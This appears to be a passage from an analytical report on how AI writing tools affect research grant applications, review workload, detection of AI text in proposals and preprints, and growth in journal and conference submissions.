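Times Higher Education reports that Rees and Wilsdon accept it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" whether or how AI use affected application numbers and quality. Their case for AI as a cause rests largely on timing, but most of the growth in applications to the 12 funders came in 2025, when cuts to US science were also pushing researchers to look elsewhere.

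The European Commission attributes the 2025 surge in MSCA fellowship applications to researchers outside the EU, according to Science|Business. The Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025) reports that these researchers submitted about half of that year's applications, although the group includes people in Britain and Switzerland. Applications from inside the EU must also have grown, unless they made up more than 80% of the 2024 total.

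Researchers in the United States account for about a tenth of the increase. They submitted 998 proposals for fellowships in Europe, about 650 (185%) more than the year before, according to Times Higher Education. The full effect of the US cuts could be larger, because researchers in other countries who would once have looked for jobs in the US may now apply to Europe instead, and they would not be counted as US residents.

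Applications from abroad can also be a result of AI. Naddaf reports that applicants from India and China accounted for the largest share of the increase at the Humboldt Foundation. Some of them may have applied because US jobs disappeared, and others because a language model made it easier to write a proposal in English. Subtracting all growth in foreign applications before looking for the effect of AI could remove part of that effect.

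Tight budgets can also increase the number of applications. When national funders cut back, researchers turn to the EU. Rejected applicants may then reapply, so growth in one year can add to the number of applications in the next. About 8,600 MSCA fellowship applicants failed in 2024 and more than 15,000 in 2025. If a third of them reapplied each time, returning applicants would account for nearly half of the increase in 2026, even if nobody used AI.

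In October 2026 the European Commission announced €210 million more for MSCA fellowships and doctoral training, enough for over 700 additional researchers across 2026 and 2027 (*Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions*, 2026). Without this money, the 2026 fellowship call would fund about 7% of applications. Even if 700 extra places all went to that call, it would fund about 11%, well below the 2024 rate.

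A change in eligibility rules is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in applications for the ERC's Starting Grants. Researchers used to be eligible from two to seven years after their PhD, but the ERC now accepts applicants up to ten years after it, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). The window has grown from five years to at least eight, an increase of at least 60%. If people apply at similar rates throughout the window, that could account for the entire 60% rise in applications. The previous year's 22% rise came before the change, so it must have had another cause.

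The ERC cut the Starting Grant budget at the same time, from €705 million to €594 million, and planned 373 awards instead of 421. With the previous year's number of applications, the smaller budget would have reduced the success rate from 8.8% to 7.8%. The additional applications lowered it further, to 4.8%.

### Comparisons that could isolate the effect of AI

A useful comparison would involve applicants who faced the same budgets, rules and job market but differed in how much AI could help them. The EU's MSCA programme allows a rough version because it runs several schemes under the same administration. In 2026, applications for individual fellowships rose by 27%. Applications for Doctoral Networks, in which groups of institutions train PhD students, rose by 20% to a record 1,939, according to MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026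 Call* (2026). Applications for COFUND, in which organisations run their own fellowship programmes with EU support, rose only from 136 to 141, according to the European Commission's *MSCA 2026 call to co-fund doctoral and postdoctoral programmes receives 141 proposals* (2026).

This pattern fits contest theory. Writing is a large part of the work of entering an individual competition, but an organisation that applies to COFUND also has to design a programme and help pay for it. Making writing easier should therefore have less effect on COFUND applications. However, US cuts and a shortage of jobs also affect individual researchers most directly, so the same pattern could have appeared without AI.

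A better comparison would be between two schemes at one funder for researchers at the same career stage, one requiring a long proposal and the other a nomination or a short form. Budget cuts and foreign demand should affect both, while AI should mainly increase applications to the scheme with the long proposal. A funder could also follow individual researchers. If those who started using AI began to apply more often than similar colleagues who did not, that would be stronger evidence of AI's effect than a rise in total applications. The funder would need to know who used AI, either from honest disclosure or from estimates based on the text.

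To investigate a rise in scores, the funder could mix old and new proposals, hide their dates and ask current reviewers to score them all. Higher scores for the new ones would suggest that the proposals had changed, although not necessarily that the science had improved. If old and new proposals scored equally well, it would be more likely that reviewers had become more generous. The test would work best in slow-moving fields, where a proposal's topic does not reveal its year.

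### Reviewers' workload and the time to a decision

Reviewers have to handle the growth in applications, whatever its cause. The ERC's 91 panels each meet twice a year in Brussels, first to draw up a shortlist and then to interview applicants. In the open letter *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, Leptin (2026) wrote that the system worked well when a panel had 50 to 150 proposals. Some panels now have more than 250.

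The ERC has added panel members, but a panel that grows too large stops working well as a group, and panel sessions last only a week. A panel with 40 hours for discussion could spend 24 minutes on each of 100 proposals, but less than 10 minutes on each of 250. Daily Baltic reports that the ERC no longer requires panels to discuss every proposal in depth. The ERC also planned to keep more rejected applicants from reapplying but largely backed down after protests, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*.

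More applications have not always led to longer waits. The 2025 MSCA fellowship call closed on September 10, and the Commission announced the results on schedule on February 9, despite the 65% rise. Strupler takes this as evidence of a well-functioning system, but reviewers could have met the deadline by giving each proposal less attention, and neither the announcement nor the success rate shows how long they spent reading. The Commission has allowed the same five months for the 2026 call, which drew 27% more proposals, and is further streamlining its feedback to applicants.

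UKRI's targeted calls took a median of 127 days in 2025–26, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. The funder wants to cut that to 60 days. It assessed about 30% fewer applications in 2025–26 than the year before, so rising application numbers alone can't explain the delay.

Reviewers may also make more mistakes when they hurry. In the example with bunched scores, raising the standard deviation of reviewer noise from 6 points to 8 would reduce reliability from 0.31 to 0.20. A funder could then meet every deadline while its rankings became less reliable.

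## Text analysis of grant proposals

Researchers have looked for signs of AI use in the text of proposals because application counts and review scores do not show which applicants used it. Language models use certain words, such as "crucial", "intricate" and "delve", unusually often, and these "marker words" have become much more common in research writing since ChatGPT's release.

The presence or absence of a marker word doesn't prove whether a model helped write a particular text. In engineering, a third of article abstracts contained at least one marker word before ChatGPT, and 46% contained none afterwards, according to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026). But across thousands of texts, researchers can easily measure even a small change in word frequencies and use it to estimate how much of the text a model wrote or changed.

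### Estimating the share of AI text

The main study of AI use in grant proposals uses a method that Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed for peer reviews (*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, 2024). The method estimates α, the fraction of sentences in a whole collection that a language model wrote or substantially changed, without determining whether a model wrote any particular review.

The method needs two sets of sentences, one written by people before ChatGPT existed and one written by a model. Researchers count how often each word appears in each set, then look at the collection they want to study.

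Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in the collection. If a fraction α of the collection is AI text, then:

2% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 11%

The solution is α = 10%, because the word is 1 percentage point more common in the collection than in human text, and it would be 10 points more common if AI had written the whole collection.

Real estimates combine many words. For each sentence x, researchers calculate P(x), the probability that a human sentence would contain the same combination of words, and Q(x), the same probability for an AI sentence. They do this by multiplying the frequencies of the words that appear with the probabilities that the other words on their list would be absent. They then choose the α between 0 and 1 that gives the largest value of:

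sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

The part in square brackets is the probability of finding sentence x in a mixture of human and AI text, so the chosen α makes the whole collection most probable. With a single word, this gives the same 10% as the simple equation.

Multiplying the frequencies treats words as independent, which they aren't. To see whether this mattered, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions and found that the method's estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true AI share. When they had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimated AI share, α, barely rose. When ChatGPT expanded short outlines into full reviews, the method estimated the AI share accurately.

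These tests suggest that α mostly measures AI drafting rather than language correction, but the two are hard to separate in practice. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) examined papers whose authors disclosed AI use. Almost all said they had used it for grammar, clarity or language editing, yet their papers contained marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate. Some authors may have understated their use, and others may have asked a model to make a paragraph clearer and accepted a complete rewrite.

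An estimate of α also depends on which model wrote the AI sentences and what instructions it had. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, cite two teams that studied the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. One team estimated that AI had affected 35% of the text, and the other estimated 18%.

The choice of human sentences also matters, because some people already wrote a little like ChatGPT. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) applied the method to journal abstracts from 2021, when the true AI share was almost zero. The average estimate was about 4%, but it was 9% for the United States and 17% for economics and management. The errors varied much less when Wu and Yao compared each group's writing with earlier writing from the same country and field. An α of 10% may therefore indicate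 AI use in physics but ordinary style in economics, so changes over time within one field are more trustworthy than differences between fields.

### AI use in proposals to two US agencies

In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues used this method to study the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic science.

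Two large research universities gave Qian and colleagues confidential access to about 1,600 NSF proposals and 4,100 NIH proposals, including rejected ones, which outsiders can almost never study. The researchers also collected the public records of about 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards. All the proposals and awards had actual or requested start dates between 2021 and 2025.

The analysis covered only the abstracts. An applicant who wrote the research plan by hand and asked a model to summarise it could therefore have a high α, while one who had a model write the plan and then wrote the abstract by hand could have a low α.

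Qian and colleagues used 6,000 abstracts from each agency, all for awards that started in 2021, as examples of human writing. To produce AI versions, they had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, reduce each abstract to bullet points and then expand the points into a full abstract. This imitates an applicant who gives a model notes and asks for finished text.

The estimated AI share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023, in both the confidential proposals and the public awards. It was lower on average at NIH than at NSF.

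Qian and colleagues also estimated α for each abstract. Among grants starting from 2023 to 2025, the estimates had two peaks, one near zero and the other around 10–15%. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a split between applicants who largely avoid AI and applicants who use it substantially. The same two peaks appear in every field they examined.

The split may be real, but it could arise partly because the abstracts are short. In a ten-sentence abstract, α will be about 10% if one sentence strongly resembles AI text and zero if none does, so few abstracts can land in between. The second peak also doesn't mean that AI wrote 10–15% of the text in those abstracts, since a model that lightly edited every sentence could produce a similar estimate. Plotting the same estimates for abstracts from 2021 would show whether a smaller second peak was already there.

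### Similarity to earlier awards

Qian and colleagues then asked whether proposals with more AI text were more similar to projects the agency had recently funded. They measured distinctiveness, or how much a proposal's text differs in meaning from the projects the same agency funded the year before.

Qian and colleagues used SPECTER2, a program that turns a scientific text into a long list of numbers, to measure how much each abstract differed from work the agency had recently funded. Texts about similar subjects get similar lists, even when their wording differs. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the cosine distance between two lists is 0 when the arrows point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Qian and colleagues calculated each abstract's average distance from all the abstracts the agency had funded in the previous year, then ranked these averages within each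 agency and year. An abstract at the 60th percentile is further from the previous year's awards than 60% of the abstracts from the same agency and year.

A simple comparison of AI users with everyone else would be misleading. Suppose one researcher studies popular topics and always uses AI, while another studies obscure ones and never does. AI would seem to make proposals more conventional even if neither researcher had ever changed a topic because of it. Qian and colleagues therefore compared each investigator's proposals with other proposals by the same person:

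distinctiveness = β × α + adjustments for investigator, field, year and funding amount

Adjusting for the investigator removes the effect of anything about a person that stays constant, such as a lasting taste for unusual topics, so β measures how distinctiveness differs between the same person's proposals when one has more AI text than another.

For awards, β was about −18 at NSF and −24 at NIH. If a researcher won two NSF awards, one with an α of zero and one with an α of 25%, the second would rank 4.5 points lower on average. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of α was associated with a drop of about 5 points at NSF and 4 at NIH. The confidential proposals showed the same pattern.

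A drop from the 50th percentile to the 45th is small for any one proposal. Before adjustment for investigator, field and year, α and award size together explain less than 3% of the variation in distinctiveness among NSF awards and about 0.5% among NIH awards, so other factors matter more to how unusual a proposal is. Still, a small shift could add up if most applicants made it.

The comparison also works only for investigators who appear more than once in the data. Only about 24% of investigators in the NSF award data do, and 21% in the NIH data. The results for awards therefore mostly describe researchers who won several grants in a few years, and may not hold for a newcomer with a single application.

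Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reported that AI use has led to "less original and more generic ideas that often replicate prior projects". This goes further than the findings of Qian and colleagues, who did not look for replicated projects and describe their results as correlations.

Qian and colleagues write that the portfolio of proposals and awards is shifting towards the centre of recently funded work, but their main analysis cannot establish this. It uses percentile ranks, which have the same average every year, so they would not change if every proposal moved closer to past awards by the same amount. The team got similar results with the unranked distances, but the adjustment for year removes any change that all proposals share. Finding out whether the whole portfolio has narrowed would require following the average unranked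 distance from year to year and allowing for changes in the agency's priorities.

Distinctiveness also does not measure how similar current proposals are to each other. Two nearly identical proposals about the same beetle would both rank as highly distinctive if the agency had funded nothing like them. If AI leads many applicants to the same new idea, this measure could miss it.

### Ideas or wording

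A model might make proposals less distinctive by steering applicants towards conventional projects, or just by describing their projects in conventional language. Qian and colleagues tested the second possibility with the 2021 abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. The rewriting changed the words but was meant to preserve the science. On average, the original and rewritten versions were almost equally far from the 2020 awards.

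The rewritten abstracts did not move closer to earlier awards. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation based on wording, which is that GPT-3.5's style makes everything look like an earlier award.

The link between AI use and lower distinctiveness does not show that AI changed anyone's ideas, because researchers may use AI more for their conventional projects. Someone might write a risky proposal by hand, for instance, and use a model to draft a routine follow-up to an earlier grant. Comparing the two would link AI to lower distinctiveness even though the researcher had chosen both topics beforehand. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which the rewriting test does not rule out.

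Applicants also ask models for more than a faithful rewrite. A biologist who studies how bats navigate might paste in the funder's call and ask for an abstract that fits it better. The model might add a sentence about guiding drones, and SPECTER2 could then place the new abstract closer to past engineering awards. The biologist would still do the same experiments, so the abstract's content would change only in how it sells the project.

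Qian and colleagues also measured how far each confidential proposal was from the same investigator's proposals over the previous two years. Proposals with a higher α were no further from the earlier ones. This suggests that researchers were not using AI to move into new topics. They may have changed their emphasis slightly or used AI for routine work.

The findings may also depend on the choice of detector. Qian and colleagues repeated the study with AI text from three other models: Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 2. All three gave estimates of α that correlated strongly with the originals, and the results were broadly similar. But with Gemini, the link between α and distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. Qian and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is a better match for what applicants used, since ChatGPT dominated in 2023. That is reasonable for the early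 grants but less so for those that started in 2025, when many applicants would have had newer models. The link between α and distinctiveness needs confirmation because it depends on the choice of reference model.

Evidence from published papers suggests that even the effect on wording is mixed. Holzwarth and colleagues found that biomedical authors in countries where English is not the main language once used far fewer marker words than authors in English-speaking countries, but had nearly caught up by 2025, making the two groups' writing more alike in that respect. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined every paper from a leading conference on how people use computers and found that vocabulary had become more varied. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT, but phrase sharing returned to its historical level in 2026. Words such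 as "crucial" can therefore become more common without writing becoming more alike overall.

Current evidence supports a modest link between AI text in proposals and similarity to past awards, and suggests that wording alone does not explain it. To show that AI changes the ideas, researchers would need to run an experiment that randomly assigns some applicants access to a model.

### Funding success and later papers

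Qian and colleagues also looked at which proposals won funding and how many papers the winners published. The table compares grants at the 25th and 75th percentiles of α, after the same adjustments as before.

| Outcome with more AI text | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | No detectable difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
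| Papers published so far | No detectable difference | About 5% more |
| Highly cited papers (top 5% in their field and year) | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

An increase of 4 percentage points matters in a competition where most applicants are rejected. If a researcher's usual chance of an NIH grant were 20%, this increase would raise it to 24%.

Qian and colleagues had decisions for only about 800 of the NSF proposals from 2023 to 2025, compared with about 1,800 at NIH. The margin of error for NSF is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one at NIH, so these data do not show that the two agencies treat AI text differently. The contrast in the number of papers is more convincing because it comes from tens of thousands of awards.

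Qian and colleagues find a positive link between AI text and NIH funding only when they compare proposals by the same investigator. Without that restriction, proposals with more AI text were not detectably more successful. AI may have helped, but the people who used it most may have had weaker chances to begin with, because they were early in their careers or writing in a second language. Comparing different people would then hide the benefit.

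The same person's later proposals may also have had more AI text and been better for other reasons. NIH applicants can revise a rejected application using the reviewers' comments and resubmit it. If a researcher wrote the first version without AI and revised it with ChatGPT, the second version could succeed because of the reviewers' advice. The adjustment for year accounts for changes that affect everyone, but not for one person's progress with one proposal.

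The finding about papers has a similar weakness. A researcher who starts using AI for proposals probably uses it for papers too, and may publish more even if the grant supports the same research as before. The 5% increase in papers also appears only when Qian and colleagues adjust for the investigator.

The available follow-up covered only one or two years after each award. Publications typically peak two to four years after a grant starts, and some of the earliest papers probably report work that began before the grant. To see how much a short follow-up misses, Qian and colleagues looked at NIH grants from 2011 and found that only about a third had produced at least half of their eventual papers within two years. Early output predicted later output, so the short follow-up is informative, but it could easily miss a difference that takes longer to develop.

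Highly cited papers are rare and need time to collect citations. The NIH estimate for papers in the top 5% was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It is unclear from the study whether AI leaves important work unaffected or whether it is too early to see a change.

Qian and colleagues speculate that NIH reviewers may favour step-by-step projects that reliably produce papers, and that AI helps applicants present their work in this form, but they did not test this explanation. They did check whether the contrast between NIH and NSF arose only because the agencies fund different fields. When they looked at biomedical and clinical research alone, more AI text was still associated with more papers at NIH but not at NSF.

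These results are ambiguous evidence about how AI affects selection. If AI only helped applicants score better on the reviewers' criteria, one would expect NIH to fund more of their proposals without getting more research in return. The additional papers seem to count against that explanation. However, the number of papers is itself a proxy for research, and AI can raise it by making papers easier to write.

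### Marker words at three funders

*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) took a simpler approach and counted how often 68 marker words and phrases appeared in 221,425 abstracts of grants funded by NSF, NIH and UKRI. The abstracts date from late 2017 to mid-2026. The table gives the average number of markers per 100,000 words.

| Funder | Abstracts | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
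|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 96,020 | 275 | 417 | +52% |
| NIH | 80,496 | 267 | 339 | +27% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224 | 344 | +54% |

In a 400-word NSF abstract, this is an increase from about 1.1 markers to 1.7. The percentages are large because the words were rare to begin with.

Neither the abstracts nor their sentences got noticeably longer, so length cannot explain the rise. At NSF, the rise was largest in the divisions for technology, computer science, mathematics and physics, and smallest in the earth and social sciences. At UKRI, it was largest at Innovate UK and the council for biotechnology and biology, and smallest at the councils for the environment and for arts and humanities.

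To estimate how many abstracts had substantial help from AI, Naser looked at those with unusually many markers. Of the abstracts from before ChatGPT, 5% were above the 95th percentile. If 12% of later abstracts are above the same line, for example, the additional 7% probably had help. Depending on the cutoff, this method gives 4–8% of funded abstracts at NSF, 1–4% at NIH and 3–7% at UKRI. These are minimum estimates because they leave out anyone whose AI text contained only a normal number of markers, which could be most users.

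Naser studied only funded grants, so the data cannot show whether AI text was more or less common among rejected proposals. Agency staff may also have added wording to some of the abstracts after the funding decision. However, Qian and colleagues also found a rise in AI text in confidential proposals that the agency had not yet edited, which shows that applicants were already submitting such text themselves.

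The marker rates at the three funders rose together at first, then diverged. By 2026, the rates at NSF and UKRI had fallen well below their 2024–2025 peaks. The rate at NIH kept climbing, even though NIH had said in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work. Many of the grants NIH has awarded since then would have come from applications written before that rule.

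### Why the markers can fade while AI use grows

Naser warns against taking the fall at NSF and UKRI as evidence that applicants are giving up on AI, because it could also come from better models, a different mix of fields, new editorial practices at the agencies or incomplete data for the latest months. Writers who know about the markers may also remove them.

There is good evidence that writers avoid words associated with ChatGPT. In March and April 2024, several studies publicised words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve", "intricate" and other well-known examples began to decline in the abstracts of scientific preprints almost immediately. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracts less suspicion, kept becoming more common. A new version of ChatGPT came out in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta argue that the decline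 started too early for it to be the main cause.

The words are easy to avoid. When Geng and Trotta told a model not to use four of them while revising abstracts, it used them less but did not eliminate them.

Words also go in and out of fashion without AI, but usually more slowly. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) compared nine three-year periods and found that many more style words rose and then fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier period. Thelwall's *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) likewise found that some marker words in journal articles declined between 2024 and 2025 while others continued to rise.

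The one-word example shows how this can distort a detector's estimate. At first, the word appears in 11% of AI sentences and 1% of human sentences, and AI accounts for 10% of the text, so the word appears in 2% of all sentences. Suppose AI's share then doubles to 20%, but newer models and careful editing reduce the word's frequency in AI sentences to 5%. The word now appears in 1.8% of all sentences. A researcher who still assumes 11% will estimate an AI share of 8% and wrongly report a decline.

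Something like this seems to have happened in astronomy. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. They also estimate that the share of papers written with AI assistance rose from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Astronomers also write grant proposals, and they are unlikely to have stopped using AI for those while using it more for papers. A real decline in AI use is therefore one of the less likely explanations for the fall at NSF and UKRI, although nobody has yet done the same analysis on grants.

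The problem also affects Qian and colleagues' study, since they trained their detector on GPT-3.5. By 2025, an applicant who used a newer model and edited its text carefully might have had a low α, while one who pasted in unedited text would have had a high α. To that extent, α measures careless use of AI rather than AI use in general. If people take less care over routine proposals, this could also help explain why proposals with a high α tend to be less distinctive.

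Saad and Ting corrected for fading markers by recalibrating their estimates against 392 papers whose authors had disclosed AI use. If marker words become rarer in those papers, the method assumes that AI-assisted text contains fewer of them, not that AI use has fallen. They also ran checks with words that AI use should not make more common, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". From these words alone, a method that Holzwarth and colleagues had designed for biomedical papers gave an apparent AI share of 51%, because astronomy papers had become longer and any given word was more likely to appear at least once. Naser's counts avoid this particular error because they are rates per 100,000 words.

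A funder could recalibrate in the same way if enough applicants disclosed their use of AI, which NSF already encourages. But in astronomy, fewer than 1% of papers in 2025 contained a disclosure, and authors who disclose may write differently from AI users who don't. If those who disclose used marker words twice as heavily as those who don't, Saad and Ting's estimate for 2025 would rise by 22 percentage points.

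## Submissions to journals and conferences

Academic papers are much easier to study than grant proposals because scientists in many fields post them online as preprints before any journal or conference accepts them. Preprint collections include papers that reviewers later rejected, and they show who wrote each paper and when.

### Output before and after authors start using AI

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. They checked the abstracts for AI text with the same kind of word-frequency detector that Qian and colleagues used on grants, again using GPT-3.5 output as the examples of AI writing. They counted a researcher as an AI user from the month of her first paper with an estimated AI share above a set threshold. They then compared her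 output before and after that month with that of similar researchers who had no such paper. They excluded the core AI subfields, which were growing quickly anyway.

| Server | Main fields | Preprints | Rise in output, all AI users | Rise, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 1.2 million | 36% | 43% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 221,000 | 53% | 89% |
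| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 676,000 | 60% | 89% |

Researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, a rough proxy for native English speakers, had smaller gains, from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. This would be expected if AI saves the most time for people writing in a second language. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that the language of abstracts had recently changed most among scholars in non-English-speaking settings, although they did not measure output.

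However, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the way Kusumegi and colleagues dated the start of AI use can produce a rise like this even if AI has no effect.

Suppose the detector flags each paper with a probability of 20%, for reasons unrelated to AI. It will flag at least one paper in 20% of the months when a researcher posts one paper, but in 59% of the months when she posts four. The first month with a flagged paper, which is taken as the start of AI use, therefore tends to be a busy one. The month before it tends to be quiet, because it can't contain a flagged paper and months without flagged papers tend to have few papers. Kusumegi and colleagues measured later output against that quiet month, so output would seem to rise even if the researcher's habits never changed.

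If a researcher's papers appear at random at a steady average rate, and the detector flags each with probability p, then:

later output / output in the month before = 1 / (1 − p)

With p at 30%, output seems to rise by 43% although nothing has happened.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv part of the study and then replaced the detector with rules that cannot detect AI use. The table shows their results converted to percentages. Their reconstruction does not match the published figures exactly, partly because some details of the original detector are not public.

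| How the study picked a researcher's first "AI" paper | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| AI detector, as in the original study | About 43% |
| Abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | About 45% |
| At random | About 35% |
| AI detector, applied to years before ChatGPT | About 12% |

Researchers may still write more papers with AI, and Renault and colleagues do not deny this. But a method that finds the same rise among people who use the word "data" provides very little evidence that AI increases output.

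The larger gains for non-native writers come from the same method. If the detector flagged 20% of native speakers' papers and 45% of non-native speakers' papers, the formula would give apparent rises of 25% and 82%, even if AI saved neither group any time. Heavier AI use by non-native writers could therefore produce such a gap by itself. Kusumegi and colleagues warned that their start dates might be linked to productivity and that they had not shown cause and effect.

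### Complex prose and the quality of papers

Kusumegi and colleagues' other main finding does not depend on when anyone started using AI. They asked whether papers with more complex writing are better papers, and measured complexity with a standard readability formula:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A lower score means more complex text, but the formula does not measure whether the writing is clear or well organised. It is very sensitive to long words. Raising the average word length from 1.8 to 2.0 syllables changes the score about as much as adding 17 words to every sentence. This sensitivity matters because AI seems to affect words and grammar differently. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) finds that words in preprint abstracts have become longer since 2022 while sentence structure has become simpler, and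 Lin and colleagues found a similar split.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. Both results held on all three servers. They found the same reversal when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

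A reviewer who cannot tell which papers are AI-assisted learns little from their style. Suppose half of all papers are AI-assisted. Among the others, 40% of the plainly written papers and 50% of the complex ones get published, and among the AI-assisted papers these rates are reversed. The reviewer will see 45% of both plain and complex papers get published. This is roughly what signalling theory predicts when a feature of a document that was once hard to produce becomes easy.

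Publication is a weak measure of quality, though. The study covered papers posted from January 2023 and counted those published by June 2024, so the oldest had 18 months to get through review and the newest had almost none. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for month and field, but good papers that went to slow journals could still count as failures.

The reversal also appeared in a check that used reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These scores avoid the problem of slow journals, but like publication decisions, they come from people who read the prose. If reviewers had grown tired of text that sounded like ChatGPT, they would have marked it down even when the science was sound. Authors who paste in AI text without editing it may also be careless about their experiments,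 in which case complex prose would be a sign of carelessness rather than a cause of rejection.

Kusumegi and colleagues write that complex AI language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Their results suggest that it didn't fool reviewers very well, since the AI-assisted papers with the most complex prose did not do well. The data stop in mid-2024, and reviewers may find the output of newer models harder to spot. A better test would be to have reviewers score the same research written up in two styles, or to check years later whether other scientists could reproduce the results.

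### Growth in submissions

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the next two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

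Boboris considers AI tools one of the causes. The boom in AI research is another, but it can't explain all of the growth. According to 闻 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, but the other categories also roughly doubled. arXiv's staff also complain of papers with little content, and of "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several.

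On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, including any that it rejects. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The daily rate was almost unchanged from September, which has one day fewer. One month is too short to judge the policy, but most of the growth may come from people who submit one or two papers, which would limit the effect of a per-person cap.

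Conference submissions have grown even faster. The table shows the change from the previous edition for four conferences. The organisers of one, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), compiled most of the underlying figures for *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*.

| Conference, 2027 edition | Field | Change in submissions |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Machine learning | About +200% |
| STOC | Theoretical computer science | About +108% |
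| ITCS | Theoretical computer science | +66% |
| SODA | Algorithms | +50% |

Submissions to ICLR rose from about 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. In 2024, the conference collected about four reviews per paper. At that rate, it would need more than 230,000 reviews for 2027.

STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, then roughly twice as many for 2027. This looks more like a sudden change in how easily people can produce papers than the gradual growth of a field. Submission counts in machine learning are less informative about the effect of AI drafting, because the field has been attracting people and money for years and resubmitted papers add to the count.

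### References, real and invented

Kusumegi and colleagues found some evidence against the common worry that AI sends everyone to the same famous papers. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came through Google. They also opened slightly newer papers. Researchers whose own papers showed signs of AI cited books 12% more often than before, and the works they cited were about four months newer on average. These differences are small, but they point towards more variety.

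The comparison covers only references to works that exist. Mathijs de Vaan, a co-author of the study, told the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' magazine that his team is studying invented references separately (*LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, 2026).

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, carried out the best-known audit of fabricated references. It scanned the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and in January 2026 reported at least 100 fabricated references in about 50 papers, or roughly 1% of those accepted. If an average paper cites 50 works, about one reference in 2,400 was fake.

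Each of these papers had got past several reviewers, which suggests that reviewers rarely look references up. A fabricated citation is good evidence that the authors did not check that part of the text, but it does not mean the paper's result is wrong. The 1% figure is a poor measure of careless AI use in general, because an author can find and delete a fake reference in a minute with a search engine, and a model that searches the web while it writes will mostly cite real papers. It may still cite them for claims that are not in them, and catching that means reading the cited work, which takes much longer than checking that it exists.

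### Correct papers that their authors may not understand

AI can improve papers as well as make weak ones look better than they are. Several conferences have offered authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which looks for errors in a manuscript before submission and sends its comments only to the authors. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, report a survey of authors at the machine-learning conference ICML. Among respondents with theoretical results, 35% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said its comments had prompted them to run new experiments. Fixing a gap in a proof improves a paper's substance, but the survey may overstate how often this happens, because authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely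 to respond and Google helped write the report.

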